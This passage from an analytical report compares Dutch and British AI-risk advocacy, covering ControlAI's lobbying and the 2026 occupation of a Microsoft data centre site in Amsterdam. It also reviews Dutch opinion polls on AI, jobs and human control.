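The Dutch campaigners were early. The House had adopted the motion about losing grip on AI seven months before ControlAI started contacting British politicians. According to lgonza and their co-author, only one sitting legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had by then signed a statement on AI extinction risk. The Observatory started before ChatGPT, when it could not yet cite a warning signed by the heads of the leading AI companies. A British politician whom ControlAI emailed in 2025 had probably used a chatbot and read such warnings in the newspaper.

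There is much less evidence that the Dutch campaigners were unusually effective. In the press, they did about as well as ControlAI. The Observatory reported four articles in Time and about 20 other media items in two years, while Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reported 18 publications in little more than a year. In parliament, ControlAI can name more than 100 people who support its statement and can often say when it met them. The Observatory can point to meetings, debates and motions that resemble its proposals, but nobody has shown that it caused any of the motions.

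The difference is due partly to money and partly to method. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 employees, while the Observatory relied on small grants. After its first debate, the Observatory hoped that two politicians would use what they had heard, whereas ControlAI asks every politician for a specific commitment and records the answer.

ControlAI has since tried the same method in Canada, where one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Parliamentary hearings followed, for which ControlAI claims credit. The witnesses included Connor Leahy and Max Tegmark, who had both spoken at the Observatory's debates in Amsterdam. If ControlAI's account is right, one persistent person can make AI risk visible in a parliament without an electoral system like the Dutch one or 4,000 motions a year. That would make the presence of two early founders a more plausible explanation for the Dutch case,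 and would make the case less remarkable.

### The occupation in Amsterdam

On 6 November 2026 the Dutch group Geef Tegengas ("Push Back") occupied the building site of a Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam. Protesters climbed the fence with ladders or cut through it, and some hung a banner that said "down with datacentre, fuck AI" from a crane, according to Metro's *Tientallen actievoerders op bouwplaats Microsoft-datacentrum* (2026). Riot police used batons and pepper spray.

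Estimates of the turnout differ widely. Metro, citing the news agency ANP, reported dozens of people on the site and about 100 supporters from other groups outside it. Delo's *Protestniki v Amsterdamu poskušali zasesti Microsoftovo gradbišče* cites Reuters for about 100 on the site, and a Geef Tegengas spokesman for about 500 there and several hundred more outside. The Hungarian news site 444 reported that organisers and local media counted several hundred on both sides of the fence. The lower figures came from news agencies and the highest from the organisers, who had an interest in reporting a large turnout, but people also came and went during the day.

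The protesters' complaints were mainly about electricity, housing and whose data Microsoft stores, and had little to do with machines escaping control. Geef Tegengas said the data centre would use as much electricity as all the households in Amsterdam, but Africanews noted that nobody had independently verified this. The group also said that construction would delay 30,000 new homes. The city has warned that a shortage of grid capacity threatens plans for homes and schools, so this complaint has some official support, even if the number is wrong. In a statement published in Blik op Nieuws' *Honderden activisten bezetten bouwplaats datacenter Amsterdam*, Geef Tegengas also objected that Microsoft stores data for the Israeli army and the American immigration service ICE.

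A spokesman, Nathan Timmer, came closest to objecting to AI itself, but his objections were to how people would use it. In CNA's *Protesters break into Microsoft data centre site in Amsterdam*, he says the building will serve only "AI slop", AI warfare, surveillance and genocide.

Geef Tegengas had opposed Microsoft before data centres became a common target. In August 2025 about 15 of its members chained themselves to the gate of another Microsoft data centre, in Middenmeer, and demanded that the company delete data belonging to Israeli intelligence services, according to Hart van Nederland's *Pro-Palestijnse activisten blokkeren datacentrum Microsoft in Middenmeer*. The Amsterdam occupation therefore included people who were already protesting about Gaza. Extinction Rebellion also supported the occupation, and had thrown balloons filled with acid and paint over the fence in July. The Dutch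 tradition of direct action eventually extended to AI through protests at a building site rather than through PauseAI.

Even the lowest estimate for the occupation, including the supporters outside, is several times the 25 people PauseAI counted at its protest in Amsterdam the year before. The comparison is only partial evidence of which concerns bring Dutch people onto the street. Geef Tegengas could combine several causes and had allies with members of their own, while PauseAI asked people to come for one unfamiliar danger. Protesters can also physically stop work on a half-built data centre, at least for a day, but they have no such way to stop a training run in California.

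The protest was not unique to the Netherlands either. More than 100 groups in 15 European countries had planned actions that weekend for a moratorium on large new data centres. A dozen people protested in Berlin, and more than 1,000 had demonstrated in Milan the month before. PauseAI also wants a moratorium, and fewer data centres would leave AI companies with less computing power. But a campaigner against high electricity use could accept a data centre with its own wind farm, while PauseAI would still object if a company used it to train a dangerous model.

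### What Dutch people worry about

Recent polls suggest that many Dutch people worry about AI, mostly in connection with work. Statistics Netherlands' *Almost half of workers believe AI could do their job* (2026) reports that 41 per cent of workers surveyed in 2025 thought AI could do part of their job and 4 per cent thought it could do all of it. Almost half of these workers were concerned about the consequences. Yeni Şafak's *Three-quarters of Dutch adults fear AI will cause job losses, survey finds* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, about three-quarters of adults expected AI to cause job losses and 64 per cent feared that workers would lose skills.

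Ipsos' *AI* (2023), an older poll, gives some idea of how people weighed the present harms. In July 2023, 58 per cent worried about what AI software did with their personal data, while 11 per cent feared that it would take their own job within five years. The 11 per cent can't be compared with the three-quarters in the later poll, because people can expect job losses without expecting to lose their own job. Two and a half years after a cabinet resigned over the benefits scandal, 47 per cent still wanted banks or public bodies to use AI against fraud. The scandal changed the politics of algorithms more than it turned the public against using them.

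None of these figures measures fear of extinction. The best available Dutch figure for that is still from the Observatory's early, small survey, in which 11 per cent named AI as a likely cause of extinction. But KPMG's *AI vertrouwensmonitor 2025* (2025) covered human control. Of 1,013 people who had heard of AI, 83 or 84 per cent agreed with each of three statements: that a person should always be involved in AI's decisions, that AI should never decide alone on matters that directly affect their lives, and that the law should keep AI systems under human control. They also doubted whether such control would remain possible.

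This is the most encouraging result for the campaigners, but it is easy to agree with a statement that requires no action, and most people were probably thinking of a doctor or a benefits office rather than a superintelligence. The respondents also saw more opportunities than threats in AI. A common worry does not necessarily lead to protest, either. Far more people expect job losses than have ever demonstrated about AI, and the crowd in Amsterdam had come mainly because of concerns about electricity, homes and Microsoft's customers.
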